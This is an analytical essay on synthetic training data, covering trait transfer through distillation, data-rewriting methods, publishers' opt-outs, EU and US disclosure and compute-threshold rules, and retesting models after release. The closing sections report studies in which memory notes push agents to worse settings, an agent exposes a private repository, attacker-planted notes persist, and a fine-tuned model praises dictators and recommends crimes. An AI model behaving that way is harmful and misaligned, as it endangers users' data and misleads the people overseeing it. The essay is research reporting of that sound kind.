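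These experiments only weakly support the laboratories' case against their Chinese rivals. Alibaba trains Qwen, not a copy of Claude, and the wolf tests do not show that a trait would pass between models from different companies. In any case, Anthropic worries that Claude's safeguards do not pass on. The risk of passing on a trait is more plausible inside one company, which may use a model to write training data for a copy of the same model, possibly through an adapter.

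These results suggest that developers should keep a record, not needed for ordinary training data, of which model wrote the distilled data and what instructions that model had at the time. A developer can check a newspaper article for errors by reading it, but nobody could have learned from reading the numbers that the teacher model had been told to love wolves. That instruction was in the teacher's context and didn't change its weights, yet it led to a lasting change in the student. The developer should also test the student both with the system prompt used in its training and without one.

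## Synthetic data and the obligations attached to its sources

Developers now train models on large amounts of text that another model generated from someone else's document. Most rules about training cover the document but don't mention text derived from it, so a publisher's refusal to allow training can become ineffective once a model has paraphrased the article.

### Three ways to make training data

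The first method is to rewrite existing documents. *From Data to Device* used a model with 8 billion weights to rewrite 83.93 billion tokens of German web text into 73.33 billion. The rewrites were shorter probably because the model left out repetition and chatty or uninformative passages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* also trains the rewriting model, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and supplying what the model that trains on the rewrites has yet to learn.

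Developers can also generate problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. A model attempts each problem many times, and software compares maths answers with a known result or runs tests on code. If the model is right a quarter of the time, 16 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one correct solution (1 − 0.75¹⁶). Training on the correct solutions teaches the model to do something it couldn't do reliably before. But checking the final answer can let through solutions with bad reasoning.

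The third method is to fine-tune a model on what a deployed system has already written. The provider collects conversations, removes those it is not allowed to use and keeps the ones that went well. Unlike the other two methods, this one starts with text that a model wrote for a customer, often with web pages in the model's context.

### The FinePhrase recipe

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* gives the full method for producing a rewritten dataset called FinePhrase. The researchers had a model with 1.7 billion weights rewrite web pages from FineWeb, a public collection, as maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. This produced 1.35 billion samples, totalling 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips.

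To measure the benefit, they trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. Models trained on the best ordinary web dataset scored 13.77 out of 100, averaged over 12 tests, and those trained with FinePhrase's tables scored 17.18. In earlier trials with a different rewriting model, training on synthetic text alone gave worse results than mixing it with original text. Models trained on tutorials alone scored 12.32, and those trained on tutorials and original text scored 14.30.

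Some of the gain may come from practice at the format of the tests. Each table came with a question and answer, and the table format's score on one question-answering test rose by 18.72 points. Its score fell from 9.25 to 7.66 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Still, *BeyondWeb* (2025) also reports benefits from rewriting, with gains of 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points over the strongest earlier synthetic dataset in models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

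### From an answer to a training set

Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story lets chatbots fetch its pages but doesn't allow training on them. A reader asks a chatbot why the bridge is shut. The chatbot fetches the article and explains in three sentences that the bridge has cracks, and the provider saves the conversation. Months later the provider trains a new model on saved conversations, including this one, and the model learns about the cracks.

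The article has been used for training in the ordinary sense of the words, because the new model learned from it indirectly. But the developer trained on the conversation, which may not contain the article. Which of these facts counts depends on the rule's wording and on whether the provider saved the fetched page itself, an answer that closely retells the article, or an answer that gives only the facts.

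Opt-out signals are weakest when they depend on the name of a crawler. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it respects instructions addressed to GPTBot, but a newspaper that blocks only GPTBot has not stopped ChatGPT-User from fetching its pages during a conversation. OpenAI may then train on that conversation unless the user has opted out, which is the only refusal the document describes for conversations. The document mentions no check on whether a saved answer draws on a page whose publisher refused training, though this doesn't prove that such answers reach the training set.

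The IETF's draft vocabulary does better because it describes a use rather than a crawler. Participants agreed in April that a refusal of training covers a saved copy of a page. Version 08 of the draft is less clear about a summary, because it is a different file from the page. The broader April definition would have been easier to apply to summaries.

A licence can deal with the problem directly by restricting the answers as well as the articles, as Google has done to protect its own service. "Grounding with Google Search" lets businesses build applications whose answers draw on Google's search results. An April 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbade customers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" these "Grounded Results". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* define Grounded Results as responses that Google generates,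 so the ban covers the answer even if it contains only facts. Google Cloud was still revising its grounding terms in April 2026, when it widened copying and storage rights for one version of the product.

A newspaper could put the same kind of clause in a retrieval licence. Banning training on "the articles and derivative works" would be weaker, because under copyright law a derivative work must contain some of the original's protected expression, and a bare list of facts contains none.

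Copyright protects expression. If the answer retells the article closely, training on it makes another copy of the reporter's expression, and the provider needs a defence for that copy. Under use-by-use analysis, a good reason for fetching the page to answer a reader wouldn't automatically justify keeping the text for training. The developer in *ROSS* lost even though it trained on contractors' memos rather than the headnotes themselves. But that ruling probably helps a publisher only when the intermediate text stays close to the original.

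In Europe, a reservation under the text-and-data-mining exception applies to the work itself, so it arguably still covers a chat log that closely retells a reporter's article in the reporter's expression, even though the log carries no opt-out signal. The reservation does not cover a summary that contains only facts, because copyright does not protect facts.

| Wording | Saved copy of the page | Close retelling | Facts only |
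|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule that blocks only GPTBot | No | No | No |
| IETF version 08: using an asset "to modify the learned parameters" | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| IETF April wording: using an asset "in the production or refinement of an AI model" | Yes | Probably | Arguably |
| Licence: no training on the articles | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Licence: no training on the articles or derivative works | Yes | Yes | No |
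| Licence: no training on the articles or any answer generated from them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes, subject to defences | Yes, subject to defences | No |

Even the broadest licence binds only the company that signed it. If the reader posts the chatbot's answer on a public forum and another developer's crawler collects it, the newspaper has no contract with that developer. A publisher can most reliably prevent this by refusing retrieval too, but it then loses any links or fees that retrieval would have brought.

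### What companies must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It excludes material a model receives through retrieval "unless the model actively learns from this input data". A provider that saves retrieved pages and trains on them would therefore have to include them in its summary, but one that trains only on answers generated from those pages could say that the model never learned from the pages.

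The template has a section on synthetic data, which covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. A provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and link to their summaries. For other models, the provider must give some information, including a general description of their training data if known, where rights holders need this information or it prevents companies from circumventing the other sections.

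The template's section on synthetic data covers the data used to train the generator, but not the documents in its context. If a developer has a model rewrite a newspaper's archive, the developer reports in that section which model did the rewriting, and perhaps what it was trained on, but not which archive it rewrote. The archive might still belong in the section on crawled websites if a rewritten page counts as content "used for the training", but the template doesn't specify whether it does.

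The section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, such as adding descriptions to images. Rewriting can be hard to tell apart from cleaning. Removing stray menu text from a page is cleaning, while turning the page into a maths problem makes something new, and many rewrites do some of both. A developer that calls its rewriting "cleaning" avoids naming the model that did it, but can then hardly deny that it trained on the original pages.

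Saved conversations also fit poorly in the template's synthetic data section, which covers data created "for training", because a chatbot writes its answers for users. The template has a separate section for user data, which requires only the types of data and the services that collected it. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it had not trained the model on interactions with that model but had trained it on interactions with its other products, presumably because people had been talking to earlier models. The summary therefore includes model-written answers as user data.

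OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of synthetic data, along with unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". It gives no quantities, which the template doesn't require for this section, and doesn't describe what the unnamed models were trained on. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, grades the summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. AIAL found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, which leaves gaps in the information about the generators' own training data.

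Compliance was low at first but has improved. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries for their new models. AIAL has since found 80 summaries, but counts another 46 models that need one and seem to have none. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Days later, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL criticised ambiguous wording in many summaries, including their entries on synthetic data.

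California requires less. Its law AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Although the definition mentions source data, the law's item on synthetic data requires developers to say only whether they used the process, and lets them choose whether to explain why. A separate item requires them to disclose the sources or owners of datasets "used in the development" of the system. This could reasonably cover seed data, because a developer uses a document in development when it has a model rewrite it.

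Companies have not read the law so broadly. In OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, the whole disclosure on the subject is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) gives slightly more detail. It says that some of the company's datasets were "generated using synthetic distilled data", which suggests that the data came from another model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers have little reason to disclose more, since the law, according to Mondaq, sets out no specific penalty.

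### Model collapse since 2023

Early research gave a technical reason to distrust synthetic data. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" for what happens when each model trains on the previous model's output, as *A Tale of Tails* (2024) recounts. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand concerns bridge inspections, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions bridge inspections. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it cannot recover the subject.

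Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in each round as a mixture:

training data = (1 − λ) × human data + λ × the current model's output

The worst results come from setting λ to 1, so that no human data enters after the start. In theory, the model then ends up always producing the same outcome. This setting poorly describes how developers work, because they keep their human data and add to it.

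Researchers still disagree about how well keeping earlier data protects against model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work on simple regression in which keeping all earlier data stops the error from growing without limit, and other work arguing that this only delays collapse unless fresh human data is added each round. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Most of this work is theory or simulation, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that there has been little large-scale evidence from practical training.

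In the FinePhrase experiments, researchers varied the synthetic share of the training data from 10% to 90%. The mixture beat ordinary web text at every share and scored best between 60% and 80% synthetic. The experiments covered only one round of training, so they can't rule out a gradual decline over many rounds. But rewriting differs from the loop in the early papers because every sample starts from a document that the rewriting model didn't invent. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-6 Astra partly on the output of three predecessors is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that such loops soon ruin a model.

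Lack of variety remains a practical problem. In one test, a Qwen 3 model began 7,619 of 10,000 rewrites with the word "Problem:". A model from another family followed the format less strictly but produced better training data. Developers can manage the loss of variety if they know which text is synthetic and what produced it, so the research now supports keeping records more than avoiding synthetic data.

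### Whether derived data needs its own rule

Evasion takes little computing time. At FinePhrase's speed, one processor needs about a tenth of a second to write 1,000 tokens, the length of the bridge article. A hundred processors could rewrite an archive of ten million such articles in about three hours. A developer with lawful access could then delete the originals and train on the new text, and several of the wordings in the table would no longer apply.

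Errors are a second reason for a separate rule. When Gemini described a 25-metre dolphin pool that the Hungarian article never mentioned, the mistake reached one user. If a provider trained on that answer, the error could enter a model's weights and reappear in answers to other people. The publisher could not fix this by correcting its article, because the article did not contain the error.

There is good reason, however, to leave facts free for anyone to use. A reporter may read a rival's story and publish the same facts in new words, and a law that stopped a developer from training on such a summary would give the first newspaper some control over the news. Publishers can ask for that protection in a contract, where the other side can refuse or charge for it, but a right against everyone is much harder to justify.

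Another objection from opponents, that nobody can trace a fact through billions of documents, holds when a model writes a problem from what its weights contain, since the problem has no single source. The objection is much weaker for rewriting and retrieval, because the rewriting software opens a particular document and the chatbot fetches a particular page, and either can save the address with the new text. Tracing becomes hard only after somebody copies the text elsewhere without the record, or another model rewrites it again.

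Synthetic data may also protect privacy, for example if a developer tells the rewriting model to leave out names. But a method that rewards faithfulness to the source encourages the model to keep them, because the name of the engineer who found the cracks is part of what the article reports.

The objection about facts is a strong reason not to create a new property right, but only a weak reason not to require record-keeping. A developer could record which documents a generator had in its context and disclose the main collections, as the EU already requires for crawled websites. The newspaper would then know that its archive had been rewritten and could enforce any licence or copyright it has, without gaining a claim to the news about the bridge.

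## Which computation counts as training under compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of models whose training compute passes a threshold. The EU expects some developers to count toward this total the computation one model uses to write training data for another, which happens before the developer updates any of the new model's weights. California and New York also use compute thresholds. All three jurisdictions' thresholds cover the making of a model, so they exclude the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, even though it can also improve the answers.

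### Why lawmakers count operations

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before their release. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) describes benchmarks as still too immature to identify these models by testing their abilities. Training compute is easier to use. A developer has to reserve chips well before a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, and the estimate combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability.

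The opening section gave the usual formula for training compute, C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trains on the same data several times, D includes every pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so P counts only those weights. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion per token therefore has about the same training compute as an ordinary 50-billion-weight model trained on the same data.

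Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In the Commission's example, a model is trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips a little over three weeks. All operations count equally, so a developer can't reduce its total by using less precise arithmetic.

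### The two European thresholds

The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content described in the previous section.

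The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

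The Commission chose 10²³ as the amount developers typically spend on a model with a billion weights and a large amount of data. Its own examples show how loosely compute follows size:

| Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
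| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |

The largest of these models is the only one below the threshold, because its developer trained it on much less text. The Commission's April 2025 draft proposed 10²², which would have included all four. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit research and were not representative.

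Neither threshold is absolute. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider whose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or will foreseeably reach it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

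The rules have changed little since July 2025. The Commission adopted the guidelines on 19 November 2025. The adopted text, cited here in its Slovak version, *Usmernenie k AI modelu na vseobecne ucely*, keeps the July rules on what to count and corrects a few rounded figures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July and gave businesses more time to meet the separate requirements for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the 10²⁵ presumption or to the Commission's power to adjust it. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict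 access to them since 2 August. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, it means only the computation that contributes directly to weight updates. To determine whether a model has reached 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a provider must calculate its cumulative training compute, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Computation used to generate synthetic data can therefore count toward the higher threshold but not the lower one.

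| Computation | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
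| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Research that only teaches the developer's staff something, including failed data experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission explains most of these choices. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text. Evaluations are exempt because they measure a model without improving it.

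Whether compute spent on discarded data counts can depend on how a developer groups its work. A developer that keeps ten samples out of 100 counts the compute used for all 100, but it counts none if it decides the method has failed and keeps no samples. Both results are sensible, since in the failed case no data reached the model. However, a developer that runs 20 batches and trains on only two could describe the other 18 as failed experiments and leave out their compute.

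*Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, is narrower. It leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. This test is reasonable for an abandoned model but works badly for data selection, where rejected samples affect the model by helping to determine which samples are kept.

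### A total that depends on publication

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the higher threshold. The developer then has a larger model, with 400 billion weights, write a trillion tokens of problems and solutions, which it keeps private. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per weight:

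2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

It picks the best tenth, 100 billion tokens, and trains the smaller model on it:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Whether the smaller model is now presumed to have high-impact capabilities depends on the counting rule:

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training, plus all the private data it generated (the Commission's rule) | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
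| Training, plus only the tenth it kept | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training alone, because it published the data | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model is identical in all three rows. The rule on discarded samples puts it over the threshold, and publishing the data brings it back under. The guidelines refer to the data a model "is trained on", so, read literally, they might let the developer publish only the tenth of the data it used for training. Publication has some public benefit, because other developers can use the data, but it doesn't make this model safer.

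Estimation error could matter even more than the synthetic data, which adds less than 10% in this example. The Commission accepts any estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports a total of 9.7 × 10²⁴, the true total could therefore be about 1.26 × 10²⁵. A provider is expected to document its assumptions, so it can't simply choose the lowest figure in the range, but two honest companies could still reach estimates for the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

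### The teacher's training

The larger model in this example may have taken far more compute to train than the smaller one. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of this counts toward the smaller model's total, even though the smaller model learned from the larger model's output. Of the larger model's computation, only the forward passes that produced the private data count.

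Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. They would count all the compute a project uses, except what went into open resources that already existed. They report that a Commission draft did include teacher models. Under their approach, the example would total about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the same project had trained both models.

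The Commission's exemption is easier to apply when the teacher model belongs to someone else, because an outsider rarely knows how it was trained. This reason doesn't hold when a company distils its own model. The company might still have safety duties for the teacher, even if it never sells access to it. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others, and making the student model could be such a process.

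Distillation from a competitor also adds little to the compute count, however much it improves the model. Alibaba may have collected roughly 150 billion tokens from Claude. If Claude used a trillion weights for every token, a number Anthropic doesn't publish, generating those tokens would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

### The industry objection

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission not to count any compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that the final training mixture seldom includes a whole generated dataset, so there is no direct connection between the compute used for generation and the data used in training. It also argued that working out the compute behind the portion used is technically infeasible.

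The second argument would be good if the Commission counted only that portion. But discarded samples count too, so a developer mostly needs to know how many tokens its generating model processed and how many weights that model has. It can record both as it goes, and the 30% margin leaves room for error. Casper and colleagues, who want more computation counted, also recommend accepting reasonable estimates.

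The objection is stronger for data with a complicated history. A developer may use one synthetic dataset to train five models, and the guidelines don't specify whether to divide the compute used to generate the data among them. Counting it in full for each model seems closer to the guidelines' purpose, since each model benefits from all of the data. A developer that buys a dataset may also not know how many samples the seller discarded.

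It is harder to decide whether to count the compute behind saved conversations. When a chatbot answers a customer, the forward passes are ordinary use and nobody counts them. If the provider later trains a new model on the conversation, the answer becomes private text written by a model, and on a literal reading the provider should then count the passes that produced it. But the AI Act refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities, and the answer was intended to serve a customer. Generating a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each with a model of 200 billion weights would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so counting them could push a new model that is close to a threshold over it.

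More broadly, the lobby paper proposed raising the higher threshold to 10²⁶, on the grounds that 10²⁵ includes less capable models than lawmakers intended, and letting companies rely on capability tests instead. The Commission has done neither so far.

### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 2.9 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify.

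The Commission uses a fraction of the original model's training computation because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation for a larger model. A modifier that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists these fixed amounts beside the main rule, but they apply only in that case.

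When a modification exceeds the one-third line, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only that modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the full safety duties.

The rule leaves a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and further training adds 2 × 10²⁴. If the original provider does the further training, it counts toward the same model, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the provider must notify the Commission. If another company does it, that company has used less than a third of the original compute and doesn't become a provider. Probably nobody has to notify the Commission in that case, although the Commission could still designate the model.

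The lobby paper had objected to the April draft's proposal to add the compute for the base model to the compute for the modification. It warned that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a trivial change, and that developers might avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. Those are good reasons to ignore very small modifications, but 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is not small. Casper and colleagues address the safety concern more directly by not counting work done only to reduce risks to society.

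### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The example model, at about a tenth of that, falls well below it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so lightly fine-tuning a very large open model doesn't make it one. The EU's one-third rule has roughly the same result. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

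SB 53's definition mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation. A developer could argue that generating data is not part of the training run, and a regulator could reply that the run depended on it. The EU's guidelines are more complicated, but they settle whether generating data counts as training.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A distilled model could therefore be covered without counting the original model's operations toward its total. This rule addresses the concern about distillation better than a compute total does, because a distilled model gets much of its ability from the original at a small fraction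 of the cost.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The agreed amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test, and SB 53 has no distillation clause. Inherited status would also have been difficult to apply, because a company that buys training data may not know which model generated it. The June version defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's outputs, which many developers now do routinely.

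### Computation spent on the answer

A threshold on training compute works best if a model's abilities are mostly fixed when training ends. This is less true of reasoning models, because they can write out long reasoning before they answer. The example model uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. Its weights and training compute stay the same, but it may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong.

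Researchers have measured the trade between compute used in training and compute used to run a model in several settings. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute during the game. If language models followed the same rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ by using about 15 times as much compute on each answer.

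Extra computation when a language model answers can replace some of its training, but the rate of exchange isn't fixed and the limits depend on the task. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) found that a small model given extra computation at answer time could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model already sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, extra pre-training worked better. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. These models are old now, and the rates have probably changed.

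In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this undermines thresholds based on training compute. If a user can make a model more capable by paying for more reasoning, a model below the threshold may be able to do what lawmakers expected only of models above it. Estimates from the same year give his argument some support. Researchers at Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, less capable GPT-4.5.

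Ord also distinguishes reasoning for customers from reasoning that a developer uses to train the next model. A developer can have a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers faster, and repeat the process. The EU's rules already count much of the compute used for the second kind, because the reasoning is private synthetic data. His argument therefore weakens the European total less than it weakens a count of weight updates alone, but it applies fully to reasoning for customers after release.

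Adding that reasoning to the total would not address Ord's concern, which is how much computation somebody can use on a single problem. The total would mostly measure how many customers a company has. Suppose a service built on the example model answers a billion questions a day, using 10,000 tokens for each. It would use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and pass 10²⁵ in two and a half days. A less popular service with the same model might take years.

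Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a more modest role for training compute. They treat it as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, and would not use it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. A first filter can tolerate some errors, and heavy reasoning at answer time still needs a capable model to start from. But the closer examination mainly corrects for including too many models. A model below the threshold may never get an examination that would show how well it performs with a large reasoning budget.

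Capability tests could find such a model, provided that the tester fixes the computation budget, because a result at 1,000 tokens per question may be a poor guide to what the model can do with a million. Regulators would have to set this budget, perhaps at the most a determined user could realistically afford, and raise it as prices fall. Testing every model this way would be expensive, so they would probably still need a cheap filter, though its threshold could be lower than 10²⁵.

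*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular forward pass was training or use, or whose compute total it counted toward. SB 53 partly takes this approach by including a revenue test. Regulating by company spending could miss a small company that downloads a powerful open model, spends heavily on reasoning for a few dangerous problems, and remains below any limit meant for the largest developers.

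## Safety testing when a model changes after release

A capability test measures a model as it is on the day of the test. Developers keep changing their models after release, and they change the tools, instructions and stored notes the models use even more often. Safety rules therefore have to specify which changes require a new test. A weight update is an obvious reason to retest, but a model's behaviour can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same.

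### What fixed weights make possible

Software can compute a short fingerprint of the file that holds a model's weights, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single number. A developer can use this to show that the model in service is the one its testers examined. After a weight update, the old test results describe the previous file, which is no longer in service. The developer can also guard the file against theft and, if a version causes harm, withdraw it and restore an earlier one.

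A fingerprint also detects changes that involve no learning. For example, developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Rounding can change some of the model's answers, but a rule about training might not cover it.

A model's weights determine how it responds to every context, so a tester who could try every context would need to test each set of weights only once. In practice, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible contexts. The same response can also do more damage in one system than in another. For example, a command to delete files is harmless until software runs it.

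### New tools, stored notes and longer reasoning

A company can connect a tested model to a payment system, rewrite its hidden instructions or let it reason for longer, which can help it solve harder problems. The company can also give the model a memory, usually a set of notes about the user that software adds to the context in later sessions.

Even harmless notes about a user can affect unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios, each with five or six notes. In one scenario, the user skims novels and asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with other software) to merge a large product catalogue. The user's reading habits shouldn't affect how thoroughly the agent checks the data. When the notes showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, the models moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings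 to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral.

These are worst cases, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. But the effect did not depend entirely on this refinement. When they swapped the notes between scenarios, so that notes and task shared no telling words, the effect was still 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4. In a test based on a real GitLab tool, a model made public a code repository that should have stayed private, exposing software subject to health privacy law. Safety tests run with an empty memory would not have detected any of these problems.

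Notes also change over time. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a system that keeps summarising its own notes can distort them, so that a mild preference for short reports might become an order to leave out detail. It proposes regularly comparing the notes with a log that the system can't rewrite. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents that learned from experience had drifted substantially after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats that number as a rough guide. No single step looked abnormal, so a test that compared each day with the day before could have missed the change. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that memory needs its own safety tests, such as one that checks whether a note planted by an attacker still affects later sessions.

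### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

The best-known evidence for retesting a model after its weights are updated comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects, a result they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, so the measured rate depended heavily on the choice of questions. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

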